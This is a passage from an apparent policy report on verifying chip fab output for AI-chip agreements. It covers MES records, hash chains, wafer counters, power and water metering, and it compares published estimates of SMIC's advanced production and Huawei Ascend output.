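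In a 2019 post for SEMI, Alan Weber of Cimetrix describes a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, puts each through 1,500 steps and collects about 110 gigabytes of data a minute. The reference fab is a fifth of that size, so it would collect about 32 terabytes a day. This agrees with the "tens of terabytes" that SemiWiki gives for modern fabs. *Semiconductor Fabs III* estimates 3 terabytes a day for 1,000 tools, but it assumes one reading per second from each sensor, and newer tools can send a hundred. The chipmaker AMD collected about 2 gigabytes a day in 1996, according to the National Academies' *Massive Data Sets*.

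Most of this is sensor data, which auditors would rarely need. The lot histories are far smaller. At 1,500 steps each, the reference fab's 2,400 lots go through 3.6 million steps in three months. If every step produced ten one-kilobyte entries, the full history would be 36 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Fabs keep their data for 5 to 15 years, depending on the customer, according to PDF Solutions' *Semiconductor Manufacturing Data 101*.

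### How auditors would use the records

Auditors could trace wafers forwards by choosing blank wafers at random from the store's records and following each one to a shipment, the scrap store or its present place on the line. This could expose a "scrapped" wafer that left no remains, or a test wafer that was made into processors. A modern MES can also direct non-production wafers, according to Tech Briefs' *Advanced MES Capabilities for Semiconductor Front-End Manufacturing*, so auditors could follow those too. They could trace backwards by picking finished wafers from the die bank, or dies at a packaging plant, and looking for the release that began each history. Some traces must start from physical objects to catch lots missing from the operator's lists.

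Software could also compare the MES with the tool logs, matching every job that a tool ran to a step in some lot's history. It could run inside the fab and report only the mismatches, so that inspectors never saw the recipes. If the operator had removed 13 lots from the MES but forgotten to edit the tool logs, the software would find 19,500 jobs that matched no lot (13 lots × 1,500 jobs per lot).

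Honest fabs would have mismatches too. Siemens' *Why traceability matters* (2026) warns that an MES can lose data when a lot splits. If one entry in 10,000 went missing, and each step needed one matching entry, the reference fab would have about 360 mismatches in three months. But these would be scattered across many lots, while the 19,500 mismatches would form 13 complete routes.

A more careful operator would edit the tool logs too, but this would leave gaps in the tools' time. Printing 80 layers on 318 wafers takes 25,440 scanner passes, or 212 hours at an assumed 30 seconds each. The operator could record that time as maintenance, but maintenance uses parts and often involves the supplier. It could attribute the time to test wafers, but those should appear in the silicon account. The safest option would be to record the scanners as idle. In a fab with 25 scanners, this would add less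 than six minutes of false idle time per scanner per day, which would not look suspicious to an auditor.

Equipment makers have records that the operator did not write. They know which parts they sold and when their engineers visited, and some can read a tool's data remotely. Lapedus reports that chipmakers' use of remote diagnosis software more than doubled between February and April 2020, during the pandemic. But he notes that many fabs physically separate their tools from any outside network, so a supplier may have little more than its service reports. Even these can be detailed. A sample maintenance note in *Semiconductor Fabs III* gives the wafer, the recipe and how many seconds into the step a part failed. If a supplier had a note like that about a wafer lot missing from the MES, inspectors would know where to look next.

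### A second set of books

The main objection to relying on these records is that a state and its fab could keep a true set for the engineers and a false set for the inspectors. The true set has to exist, because the fab can't run without it. Under E87, a tool must verify a carrier's identifier and contents before it processes the wafers. The MES also uses measurements from one step to adjust the next. Inspectors might therefore learn the truth from an employee with access to the real system, but they couldn't count on it.

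The false records could be a filtered copy of the real ones. To hide unreported lots, a program would leave them out and mark the tools as idle. To hide AI wafers declared as phone processors, it would change the product name, the masks, some recipes and the test maps, and leave most times and movements as they were. The operator could copy sensor readings from real phone lots instead of inventing them. One program could produce both the MES history and the tool logs, so the two would agree. Nobody seems to have tested how hard this would be in a working fab.

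Comparing the operator's records with each other would then achieve very little. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (Al Shaikh, Monjil and colleagues, 2022) proposes using data from design, manufacturing and testing to trace a security flaw back to the stage that caused it. The method assumes that a breach leaves anomalies in the data, which may not be true if the culprit writes the data.

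### Fixing the records with a hash chain

Inspectors can at least stop the operator from secretly rewriting its records later. The fab's computers would add each entry to a hash chain as it is recorded, like the one Bloom and colleagues proposed for layout edits, and send the latest hash to inspectors every few minutes. Changing any entry would alter every later hash.

In a toy version, the starting code is 20. Each entry's code is the previous code times 7, plus the number of wafers in the lot, keeping only the final two digits. For a first lot of 25 wafers, 20 × 7 + 25 = 165, so the code is 65. Suppose one wafer in a lot of 25 breaks, and a month later the operator decides to claim that six broke so that it can keep the other five.

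| Entry | Wafers in the original | Code | Wafers after the change | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 25 | 65 | 25 | 65 |
| First exposure | 25 | 80 | 25 | 80 |
| After the breakage | 24 | 84 | 19 | 79 |
| Shipment | 24 | 12 | 19 | 72 |

Inspectors received the code 12 when the lot shipped. When they recalculate the code from the altered history, they get 72, so they know something changed. With only a hundred possible codes, the operator could easily find a false history that also produced 12. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two histories with the same hash.

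Each entry should include a secret random number, because an outsider could otherwise work out its contents by hashing likely entries until one matched. The operator should send the same hash to every party at once so that it can't keep a different chain for each. It can still change any entry made since it last sent a hash, so it must send them at short intervals.

Inspectors would choose what to check only after receiving the operator's hash. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes this order for checking computations in data centres, with the operator committing to its records before inspectors sample them at random. The IAEA has a similar practice called "mailbox declarations", which Baker cites as a model for AI chips. In a fab, the operator would have to commit to a label for every carrier on the line before learning which ones inspectors would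 open.

The same proposal points out that a hash mismatch can result from a computer fault as well as from cheating. A cheater could therefore dismiss a real violation as a malfunction, but inspectors who treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The proposal recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical. Fabs would need plenty of such testing, since Lapedus found that many tools run outdated operating systems.

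### Why an unaltered log can be false

An operator who keeps two sets of books could hash the false set. If it releases 25 AI wafers and enters them as phone processors, the hashes will show only that nobody has changed the entry since, as with a design registered under a false name. If it never enters a lot, the chain will have no gap, because it links only the entries that exist.

Early commitment still makes lying harder, because the operator must choose its account before it knows what other evidence will appear. If a hidden die later turns up abroad, the operator can't add the missing wafer to its records.

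The same limit applies to recent industry work on provenance, or proof of where a chip came from and how it was made. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) summarises a talk by Prabhu Jayanna of AMD, who wants a permanent record of every major manufacturing step, cryptographic links between design files and finished chips, and third-party audits. Siemens reports that more companies are using blockchains (hash chains with copies at several organisations) to share evidence with their suppliers. These schemes mainly address counterfeiting and tampering, where an honest chipmaker wants its records to be true. Ilhan and colleagues want auditable methods that would work even between geopolitical rivals. For that, auditors would have to observe some of the production themselves.

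Inspectors could begin by placing a device on the cable between a scanner and the manufacturing execution system (MES) to copy and hash each message before the operator's software can change it. The scanner's own computers could still send false messages, so inspectors would also want sensors that do not depend on the tool, such as their own wafer counters. These would reveal unreported wafers, but they would not detect wafers that had been falsely labeled.

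Another approach is to control what the tools can do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests locking equipment to one approved design for a security processor, with any change authorised by a representative of an international body. To slip in an altered chip, a cheater would have to compromise several tools without the overseers noticing, and then get the chip past independent testing. A commercial foundry changes products far more often than equipment locked to one design. Weber's fab loads 300 recipes a minute, which would be about 60 a minute at the reference fab, so nobody could approve each one. Inspectors could more easily approve masks, which change only when a design does.

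Physical fingerprints could tie the records to the chips. SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026) describes work by Bertrand Cambou of High Entropy Security on identifying chips by tiny random differences from manufacturing. If the fab measured each die's fingerprint during wafer testing and committed it to the log, inspectors could identify a seized chip even if someone had erased its serial number. A chip that clearly came from the fab but matched no entry would be evidence of an undeclared run.

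Finally, outside parties could hold copies of the records or keep their own. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) rates the danger of malicious circuits hidden in a chip at 10 if the designer, integrator and manufacturer all collude, 8 without the manufacturer, and 6 without the designer. These scores only rank the combinations, and nobody has published a similar ranking for false production records. For an undeclared run, the packaging plant would probably matter most, since it receives the dies. If a foreign plant had a receipt for wafers that the fab never recorded, it would expose the fab's false records, however consistent they were. Customers also have reasons to help, and SemiWiki's *Semiconductor Hardware Security Assurance* lists detecting "overbuild", or unauthorised extra chips, among the measures of a secure supply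 chain.

These outside records would add little if the state made its own tools and packaged its own chips. Inspectors would then have to rely on their own measurements.

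## Measuring output from tool use, power and water

A fab that makes extra wafers has to run its machines longer and use more electricity and water. Inspectors could measure all three without the operator's records. To find 318 wafers among 60,000, though, they would need measurements accurate to about half a percent.

### Estimating wafers from scanner time

Every wafer visits a lithography scanner once for each layer. Scanners are among the most expensive machines in the building, so fabs rarely buy many more than they need, and the number of scanners tends to limit output. If one pass means printing one layer on one wafer, then

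wafers = passes made ÷ passes per wafer.

Inspectors who can't count the passes can estimate them from the number of scanners, their speed and the share of time they are fit to work, as analysts have done for SMIC. Suppose that three of the reference fab's 25 scanners use EUV, and that these three print 20 of the 80 layers. ASML's NXE:3800E, a current EUV scanner, can handle 230 wafers an hour after an upgrade, according to 業績會第一現場 (2026), in *阿斯麥2026Q1業績直播*, an automated summary of the company's results. With 90% availability over three months (2,190 hours), the three scanners could print

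3 × 2,190 × 0.90 × 230 ÷ 20 ≈ 68,000 wafers.

The fab declares 60,000, which is 8,000 below the calculated maximum. That gap is 25 times the hidden run, but it isn't evidence of cheating, because a working scanner sometimes has no wafers waiting. The maximum is also rather uncertain.

| Input | Assumed value | Plausible range | Estimated maximum in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 230 wafers an hour | 200 to 260 | 59,100 to 76,900 |
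| Availability | 90% | 80% to 95% | 60,400 to 71,800 |
| EUV passes per wafer | 20 | 18 to 22 | 61,800 to 75,600 |

If the three errors are independent, together they come to about 18%, or more than 12,000 wafers.

Speeds change after a fab buys its scanners. The same summary gives 260 wafers an hour for a newer model, and *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* reports that ASML sold more upgrades for installed EUV scanners in 2025. Fabs also make their own improvements. Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* describes changes at TSMC that reduced unplanned stoppages and let each scanner process more wafers. But layers that need more light take longer to print than the rated speed suggests. Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end* reports that the newest type, High NA, prints finer patterns but reached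 only 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests and is still available less often than mature machines.

The number of passes depends on how engineers choose to print each layer. In one 7-nanometre process, EUV replaced several exposures on older scanners and cut the number of masks for one group of layers to a third (Firrincieli, *The Environmental effect of IC Chip Manufacturing*, 2023). A fab may also print the same layer on different machines. Intel has qualified some layers of its 18A process on both High NA and ordinary EUV scanners, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026).

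Even with an exact count of passes, an inspector could not tell from the count alone whether the fab had made extra wafers or used slightly more passes per wafer. At the reference fab, 318 extra wafers would add as many passes as a rise in the average from 80 to 80.4 passes per wafer. A slight change in the product mix or a little more rework could cause that rise.

### Electricity per wafer

Inspectors could also estimate output by dividing the site's electricity use by the amount needed for one wafer. Suppose the reference fab uses 120 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in three months, or 2,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per wafer. Three published figures for electricity use per wafer would give very different estimates of its output.

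Applied Materials' *Leading Chipmakers Aim to Make New Fabs More Sustainable* says that an advanced fab starting 50,000 wafers a month uses roughly 1,000 GWh a year. In a presentation published by SEMI, a model from the Belgian research institute imec puts emissions from one 3-nanometre wafer at 1,941 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent. About 53% of that comes from electricity, calculated at 0.509 kg per kWh. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* gives a company-wide average of 34.7 kWh per mask layer per wafer.

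| Basis | Electricity per wafer | Wafers implied by 120 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials' typical advanced fab | 1,670 kWh | 72,000 |
| imec's model of a 3-nanometre wafer | 2,020 kWh | 59,400 |
| TSMC's average, for 80 layers | 2,780 kWh | 43,200 |

The model's estimate is close to the true 60,000 only because the example assumed almost the same consumption. In practice, inspectors would have to choose a consumption figure that suits the fab's processes. imec's *Environmental footprint logic CMOS technologies* calculates that a 2-nanometre wafer takes 3.46 times as much electricity as a 28-nanometre one. The figure also changes as a process matures: TSMC's 3-nanometre process printed 50% more layers per kWh in its second year of volume production than in its first. imec (2025) cautions that its results depend on assumptions about production volume and how busy the tools are, both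 of which inspectors would be trying to find out.

In 2023, TSMC's electricity use rose by 10% while its output fell. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2024) shows that shipments fell from 15.3 million wafers in 2022 to 12.0 million in 2023, a drop of 21%. The sustainability report implies that the number of layers printed fell by about 25%, but tap water use fell by only 3%. An inspector who judged production by electricity use would have concluded that TSMC was making more wafers. New fabs and more demanding processes probably explain much of the difference between output and resource use.

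### The load that never switches off

Much of a fab's electricity use doesn't depend on how many wafers it makes, because fans, chillers and humidity controls run day and night to keep the cleanroom stable. *Global virtual factory simulation for energy efficiency* (2023) attributes most of a fab's consumption to such fixed loads. In the Taiwanese fab that Lin, Huang and colleagues studied in *Integration and Application of the Fab Energy Simulation (FES) Tool*, compressed dry air was the largest user apart from the process equipment, at 22.1%.

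Production tools also have a constant load. Ehm, Ismail and colleagues explain in *Simulation for an Energy-Efficient Semiconductor Manufacturing Network* (2024) that idle machines stay on standby because a machine can take up to a week to return to its former conditions after a shutdown. At the fab they studied, infrastructure used 66% of the energy and equipment used 34%. They also cite an older rule of thumb that 70% of consumption is fixed and 30% varies with production. Applied Materials divides the total equally between process equipment and supporting facilities, but some of the equipment's half would also be fixed.

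Hopf, Ismail and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Efficient Semiconductor Manufacturing*, model a fab's consumption as a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to how busy it is. Inspectors could rearrange this to estimate output:

wafers = (total electricity − fixed electricity) ÷ variable electricity per wafer.

With a 70% fixed share, the reference fab's fixed load is 84 GWh over three months and each wafer adds 600 kWh. The formula then gives (120 − 84) GWh ÷ 600 kWh = 60,000 wafers. Because only 30% of the electricity varies with output, if inspectors misjudge the expected total by 1%, or 1.2 GWh, their answer changes by 2,000 wafers, or 3.3%.

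The 318 hidden wafers would use about 191,000 kWh, or 0.16% of the total. Spread over three months, that is an extra 87 kilowatts at a site drawing 55,000. A warm spell could easily raise the chillers' load by more than that, and routine engineering work could also change the site's load by more. TSMC reports 2,141 energy-saving measures in 2025 that together saved about 900 GWh, or 3% of its electricity. TSMC (2025) describes one that adjusts the power of EUV scanners to production needs and is expected to cut each scanner's annual electricity use by 8%. If the reference fab's three EUV scanners each draw a megawatt, this measure would save 240 kilowatts, nearly three times what the hidden wafers add.

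### Ultrapure water

Fabs rinse wafers with ultrapure water after many steps, so water use should rise with the number of steps, and the imec slides in SEMI's presentation show that it does. But the water a site buys is a poor measure of what its wafers use. TSMC took 153.3 litres of tap water per wafer layer in 2025, or 122.3 litres excluding its newly built fabs, many of which were still preparing for production. For a wafer with 80 layers, those figures give 12.3 and 9.8 cubic metres.

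Small changes in recycling can also mask the water used by a hidden run. TSMC recycled 319 million cubic metres of water in 2025, about two and a half times its tap water consumption. If the reference fab recycled in the same proportion and used 9.8 cubic metres of tap water per wafer, a 1% fall in the recycled volume would increase its water purchases by nearly 15,000 cubic metres over three months. The hidden run would need only about 3,100 cubic metres, even if all water use varied with production.

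Inspectors would do better to meter the ultrapure water piped to the tools. Recycling and cooling towers would not affect that reading, but idle tools would, because they need a trickle of water to keep bacteria from growing in the pipes. The mix of processes would also affect it. imec calculates that a wafer made at 2 nanometres takes 2.3 times as much ultrapure water as one made at 28 nanometres.

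### What meters for the whole site could catch

Suppose that, after monitoring a fab for a year or two, inspectors could predict its electricity use over three months with a standard deviation of 1%, a good result for a busy site whose machines and products keep changing. If they raised an alarm at three standard deviations, the smallest surplus they could expect to notice would be 6,000 wafers, or 10% of output. At the reference fab's yield, those wafers could hold 188,000 working AI dies, almost 19 times the detection goal.

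A hidden production line would be easier to detect than extra wafers on the declared line, because it would need its own clean air and cooling. A hidden line making 2,000 wafers a month would add about 4 GWh, or 10%, to the site's monthly electricity use, while making the same wafers on the declared line would add only 3%. The operator could power the hidden line from a generator or a second cable, so inspectors would have to check every power connection to the site as well as read the main meter. If the state controls the power company, they would also want to install that meter themselves.

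Water and electricity readings together could expose some crude false reports, such as a fab claiming it closed for a month while still using both at full production levels. Thirteen undeclared lots are far too few to show up in either reading. Combining the two would not help much, because a change in the product mix moves both in the same direction.

### Meters and counters on individual tools

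Separate meters on each tool would remove most of the fixed load from the calculation. Weather would not affect a power meter on a scanner, and inspectors could use its readings to find hours of work that the operator had recorded as idle. But Hopf and colleagues say that sensors on individual machines are rare, and Ehm and colleagues had consumption data only for whole buildings. Inspectors would therefore be asking many fabs to install meters they have never needed.

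If working and idle scanners draw nearly the same power, it could be hard to tell them apart with a power meter. SEMI's E167 standard may help. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Saving Energy In The Fab*, it lets factory software send a tool an estimate of how long it is likely to be idle. A tool with a true idle mode would show a much clearer difference in power draw between working and idling. TSMC's EUV programme, which cut the scanners' instantaneous power by 44%, may have the same effect.

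A more direct method is to count wafers at the tool. Baker calls this "in-line instrumentation" and judged that it could be part of a combination of measures with at least a 90% chance of detecting a violation. The proposal doesn't describe the instrument, but a simple version might be a light beam across the opening where a robot passes wafers to the scanner, with a clock and a camera that reads the identifier engraved on each wafer.

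With counters on all 25 scanners, inspectors would record 4.8 million declared passes in three months. If the counters missed or double-counted one pass in 10,000, the error would be about 480 passes, equivalent to six wafers. The hidden wafers would add 25,440 passes, so counting errors would not hide them. However, honest fabs also make extra passes when they rework wafers. If rework were 2% of all passes, it would account for 96,000, nearly four times the hidden run. The camera would help inspectors distinguish the two, because a reworked wafer would have a known identifier and be repeating a layer, while an unreported wafer's identifier would be missing from the operator's list.

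Wafers printed on a secret scanner would escape these counters. Inspectors could put a second set of counters on cleaning or etching machines, which the hidden wafers would still have to pass through, and look for wafer identifiers that never appeared at a declared scanner. They would also need a mask reader beside each scanner's counter to catch falsely labelled wafers.

### Who would own the counters

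If the fab owned the counters, it could falsify their readings. The tool maker would be a more independent owner, at least when it is in another country. ASML already seems to know something about how heavily customers use its scanners, since Dassen attributes part of the growth in its service sales to "higher levels of lithography tool use". But a tool maker has an interest in keeping its customers happy, and one based in the inspected state might be under that state's control. It makes more sense for the inspecting body to own the counters and the tool maker to help install them.

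The inspecting body would then have to leave its equipment in a building it doesn't control. Baker lists the usual protections in nuclear inspections: containers that reveal tampering, surveillance of the equipment, authentication of its data, and tests against known materials. For a wafer counter, inspectors could seal the sensor and its battery in one box, have the box sign every reading cryptographically, and occasionally send 25 wafers through to check that it counts 25. The IAEA's unattended monitors on the pipes of uranium enrichment plants are a precedent.

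The fab's operator would worry that the counter might be used to spy on the fab. Baker notes that some US–Soviet arms treaties let the inspected side examine the inspectors' equipment. Inspectors could similarly bring several identical counters, let the operator choose one to take apart, and install another.

Fabs would probably still resist. Semiconductor Engineering found that most users are reluctant to disturb a stable process even to save energy, and a foreign sensor beside the wafer path could shed particles or stop a scanner by mistake. Hourly counts would also reveal how fast a fab runs its tools and how often they break down, which rivals would like to know. Tool makers might fear being blamed for breakdowns or losing orders to a competitor whose machines had no counters. Some of these objections would be weaker if the box sat outside the scanner's casing, had no connection to its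 computers and released only unexplained identifiers. Engineers can also load wafers through maintenance doors, so inspectors would need seals or sensors on those.

### Downtime as cover

An operator could also record busy scanners as broken rather than idle. For the three EUV scanners, the false downtime would total only about 28 hours (6,360 passes at 230 an hour). The operator could hide it by reporting 89.6% availability when the true figure was 90%. Even long false stoppages might seem believable for High NA scanners, since Bits&Chips reports that ASML is still working to reduce unusually long interruptions.

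A counter that stays on during repairs would reveal production on a scanner reported as down. Some counts during downtime would be innocent, because engineers run test wafers after fixing a scanner. Inspectors could look up the identifiers of the counted wafers in the test-wafer account and check that those wafers had not later passed through dozens of other layers. An agreement could also require the operator to report each stoppage as it begins, so that nearby inspectors could check whether the scanner is really open for repair.

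The operator might instead claim that the repair required disconnecting the counter. Inspectors would then want a sealed power meter on the same scanner, on a separate circuit, to show whether the machine had been running. If the counter and the meter both failed during the same repair, the fab should keep the scanner stopped until inspectors have checked the equipment and counted the wafers nearby.

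## How well outsiders have estimated SMIC's output

Wafer counters and sealed meters help only inspectors whom the state lets in. SMIC is a good test of how much outsiders can learn without access. Research groups, banks, journalists and US officials have estimated its advanced production. SMIC doesn't publish the figure, so outsiders can't check these estimates against it, but they differ so much that some must be very wrong.

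### Estimates for 2024 to 2026

The lowest estimate comes from the US government. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips. TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) describes these as chips for uses such as AI training or smartphones, but Huawei alone sells tens of millions of phones. Another Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, gave a narrower estimate at a congressional hearing. He put Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend AI processors in 2025 "at or below 200,000", according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*.

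In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" and estimated that Huawei would ship four times as many. A Bloomberg story from the same month, published in Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, gave figures from unnamed people familiar with Huawei's plans. In December, McGuire set out a median and a high scenario in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) compared five estimates and cited some very low yields.

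Two sources from 2026 cover the current year. Epoch AI worked out how many processors Huawei could supply with memory. *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's column on the Chinese business site TMTPost, gives many precise figures but few sources for them.

| Estimate | SMIC's advanced wafers a month | Yield of dies | Huawei Ascend processors | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US officials, June 2025 (Wccftech) | – | – | 200,000 or fewer in 2025 | Not published |
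| CSIS, 2025 (Wccftech) | 50,000 by end of 2025 | – | About 750,000 in total | Industry sources |
| *Financial Times* and Mizuho, for 2025 | – | Nearly 40%; about 30% | – | Press report; bank's estimate |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 at end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | – | 507,000 in 2024; 805,000 in 2025; about 300,000 in 2026 | Model of fab capacity and memory supply |
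| Bloomberg, September 2025 (Gulf News) | – | – | 300,000 of the 910C in 2025; 700,000 of two models in 2026 | Unnamed insiders |
| Adamson and colleagues, October 2025 | – | 5% to 20% | – | Survey of other estimates |
| McGuire, December 2025 | – | – | 400,000 to 800,000 in 2025; 1 to 2 million in 2026 | Scenarios based on public figures |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | – | – | 800,000 in 2025; 1.5 million in 2026 | Model of memory supply |
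| TMTPost, July 2026 | 70,000 by end of 2026 | Just over 50% in 2025 | 812,000 in 2025 | Mostly unexplained |

Some of the spread comes from whether estimates count processors or dies, since the Ascend 910B has one main die and the 910C has two. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected 653,000 of the 910C in 2025, more than double Bloomberg's 300,000. Their total for both models, however, is about 1.46 million dies, compared with Bloomberg's "up to 1 million". Adamson and colleagues found a similar gap when they converted each estimate into the computing power of NVIDIA's B300 processor, with 146,000 B300-equivalents for SemiAnalysis and 95,000 for Bloomberg.

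The CSIS figure is probably a count of the 910Cs Huawei could build from TSMC dies it already had, and may not describe SMIC's output. Each 910C uses two dies, so two million TSMC dies would make 750,000 910Cs at the 75% packaging survival rate that CSIS's sources reported.

The estimates also aren't independent. The Wire China reports that Nvidia's analysis of Huawei contained no new modelling and cited CSIS, SemiAnalysis and several banks. Figures also change as people repeat them. McGuire says that SemiAnalysis expected 200,000 to 300,000 finished processors in 2025, but that is close to what Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026. Three of the estimates for 2025 fall between 800,000 and 812,000, but Epoch AI takes some of its memory data from SemiAnalysis, and TMTPost doesn't explain its number, so their agreement may be weak evidence that they are accurate.

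### What each method measures

Analysts usually start estimating wafer capacity by adding up the tools foreign suppliers sold to China, tracking where companies build cleanrooms, and working out how many wafers the tools could process. This gives a reasonable upper limit, but a tool may sit in a warehouse or go to another fab. Patel and colleagues say that Chinese companies order years' worth of tools before new export controls take effect, and that Huawei is equipping its own fabs. Some scanners, such as ASML's NXT:1980, can print either 7-nanometre chips or much older designs.

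Import figures don't count Chinese-made machines. The toolmaker Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says its newer scanners have already processed more than 10 million wafers at leading Chinese chipmakers (quoted in Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). These scanners are not advanced enough to print the finest layers of a 7-nanometre chip, but they could print the coarser layers and free imported scanners for the finer ones.

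Company accounts are more reliable but much less specific. SMIC's revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, when it used 93.7% of its capacity (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). That percentage averages all of SMIC's fabs, including those that make old and simple chips. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) splits revenue by application: 44% from consumer electronics, 17% from smartphones, 17% from industry and cars, 16% from computers and tablets, and 7% from connected and wearable devices. None of these categories is AI or data centres, so a reader can't tell which one SMIC counts the Ascend under.

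SMIC's revenue reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter, and its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited demand for "AI-related chips". According to Ma, these included power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, none of which is an AI processor. Even a perfect revenue figure would give only a loose upper limit on advanced output. At an assumed price of $10,000 per advanced wafer, SMIC's whole revenue for the quarter would equal sales of about 106,000 wafers a month, well above every estimate in the table. The 318 wafers of the hidden run would bring in $3.2 million, or 0.1% of revenue, and a small price rise would add as much.

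Teardowns provide the firmest evidence of who made a chip and on what process, but a single phone can't show how many wafers SMIC ran. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* (James, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and measured wires as little as 32.5 nanometres apart and a transistor density 38% below that of Intel's 18A process. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) also reports progress in density.

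Adamson and colleagues noted in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. They thought China might not yet have made these chips in volume, and that the published estimates might describe capacity that SMIC was not using for them.

Insiders could settle such questions, and the figures Bloomberg reported are at least consistent with each other. Huawei planned to make 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, with two dies each, and 100,000 of a new model with four dies each, which adds up to the reported 1.6 million dies. But this total includes dies already in stock and relies on Huawei's own yield forecasts. Outsiders cannot check either one or know why the sources talked.

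### From wafers to finished processors

The largest unknown is how SMIC divides its advanced wafers among customers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, a DIGITIMES commentary, call SMIC's advanced capacity a more immediate constraint than design skill. Cambricon, a Huawei rival, wanted to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, although about four in five of its dies were failing, according to Tom's Hardware. Phone processors are made on the same wafers, and Patel and colleagues thought SMIC gave a relatively small share to Huawei's Ascend because small phone dies have better yields and earn more.

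A TMTPost column gives Huawei 43% of the capacity, or 15,000 wafers a month, and Cambricon 9% to 11%, or 3,000 to 4,000. But it also gives a total of 70,000 wafers a month, and 15,000 is only 21% of that. Both companies' percentages would fit a total of about 35,000, so the column may have mixed a year-end target with a much smaller current figure.

A rough calculation for 2026 shows how much the share matters. It uses the Ascend 950, which has two dies of about 400 mm², so that 143 candidate dies fit on a wafer. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a wafer to the finished processor, which means that processors finished in 2026 began as wafers between August 2025 and July 2026. On Patel and colleagues' figures, SMIC's capacity over that period was roughly 50,000 wafers a month. If the Ascend received 10% of them, and 46% of its dies worked, the result would be:

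50,000 × 12 × 10% = 60,000 wafers

60,000 × 143 × 46% ≈ 3.9 million working dies

3.9 million ÷ 2 × 80% surviving packaging ≈ 1.6 million processors.

The 46% yield is Mizuho's 30% yield for the older, larger die, converted to the smaller die by assuming that defects cluster as they do in the reference fab. The result is close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million, but the match doesn't confirm the result because the 10% share is a guess. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

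| Input | Value used | Published or plausible range | Processors in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a month | 50,000 | 45,000 to 70,000 | 1.4 to 2.2 million |
| Share for the Ascend | 10% | 5% to 30% | 0.8 to 4.7 million |
| Yield of dies | 46% | 34% to 56% | 1.2 to 1.9 million |
| Survival in packaging | 80% | 75% to 80% | 1.5 to 1.6 million |

The highest value for the share assumes that all 15,000 of Huawei's reported wafers carry Ascend dies rather than phone processors. The yields match reports of 20% to 40% on the older die. If the 5% that Adamson and colleagues cite were right, yield would matter almost as much as the share, and output would fall to about 400,000. Setting every input in the table to its lowest value gives an output of half a million, and setting every input to its highest gives 8 million.

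A cheating operator would also want to hide the share. Outsiders have a fair idea of how many advanced wafers SMIC can make, but they know far less about which chips it prints on them, and a wafer balance doesn't show that either.

### Why processors delivered don't reveal wafers made

Outsiders can also work backwards from the number of Ascends that Huawei sells. Between the fab and the customer, however, dies can wait in storage for months or years, and some of them came from another fab. SMIC's output would be

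dies in finished processors + dies lost in packaging + growth in the stock of dies − dies from TSMC.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei got about 2.9 million dies from TSMC. Their figures imply that the Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 contained about 2 million dies, if nearly all those from 2024 were 910Bs. With 20% lost in packaging, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million, so the TSMC dies alone could have supplied every Ascend shipped in those two years. But they also expected SMIC to make roughly 2.5 million more dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Shipments of 805,000 processors would be consistent with SMIC making that many dies or with TSMC having supplied all the dies used.

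So many dies could go unused because each 910C also needs eight stacks of HBM, and US controls cut off foreign supplies at the end of 2024. Huawei and other Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM beforehand. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung alone sent China 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement, and China's total reached 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, so they forecast a fall to about 300,000 processors even though SMIC was adding capacity. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) cites another SemiAnalysis forecast, that SMIC's production of Ascend dies would rise about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of the same year.

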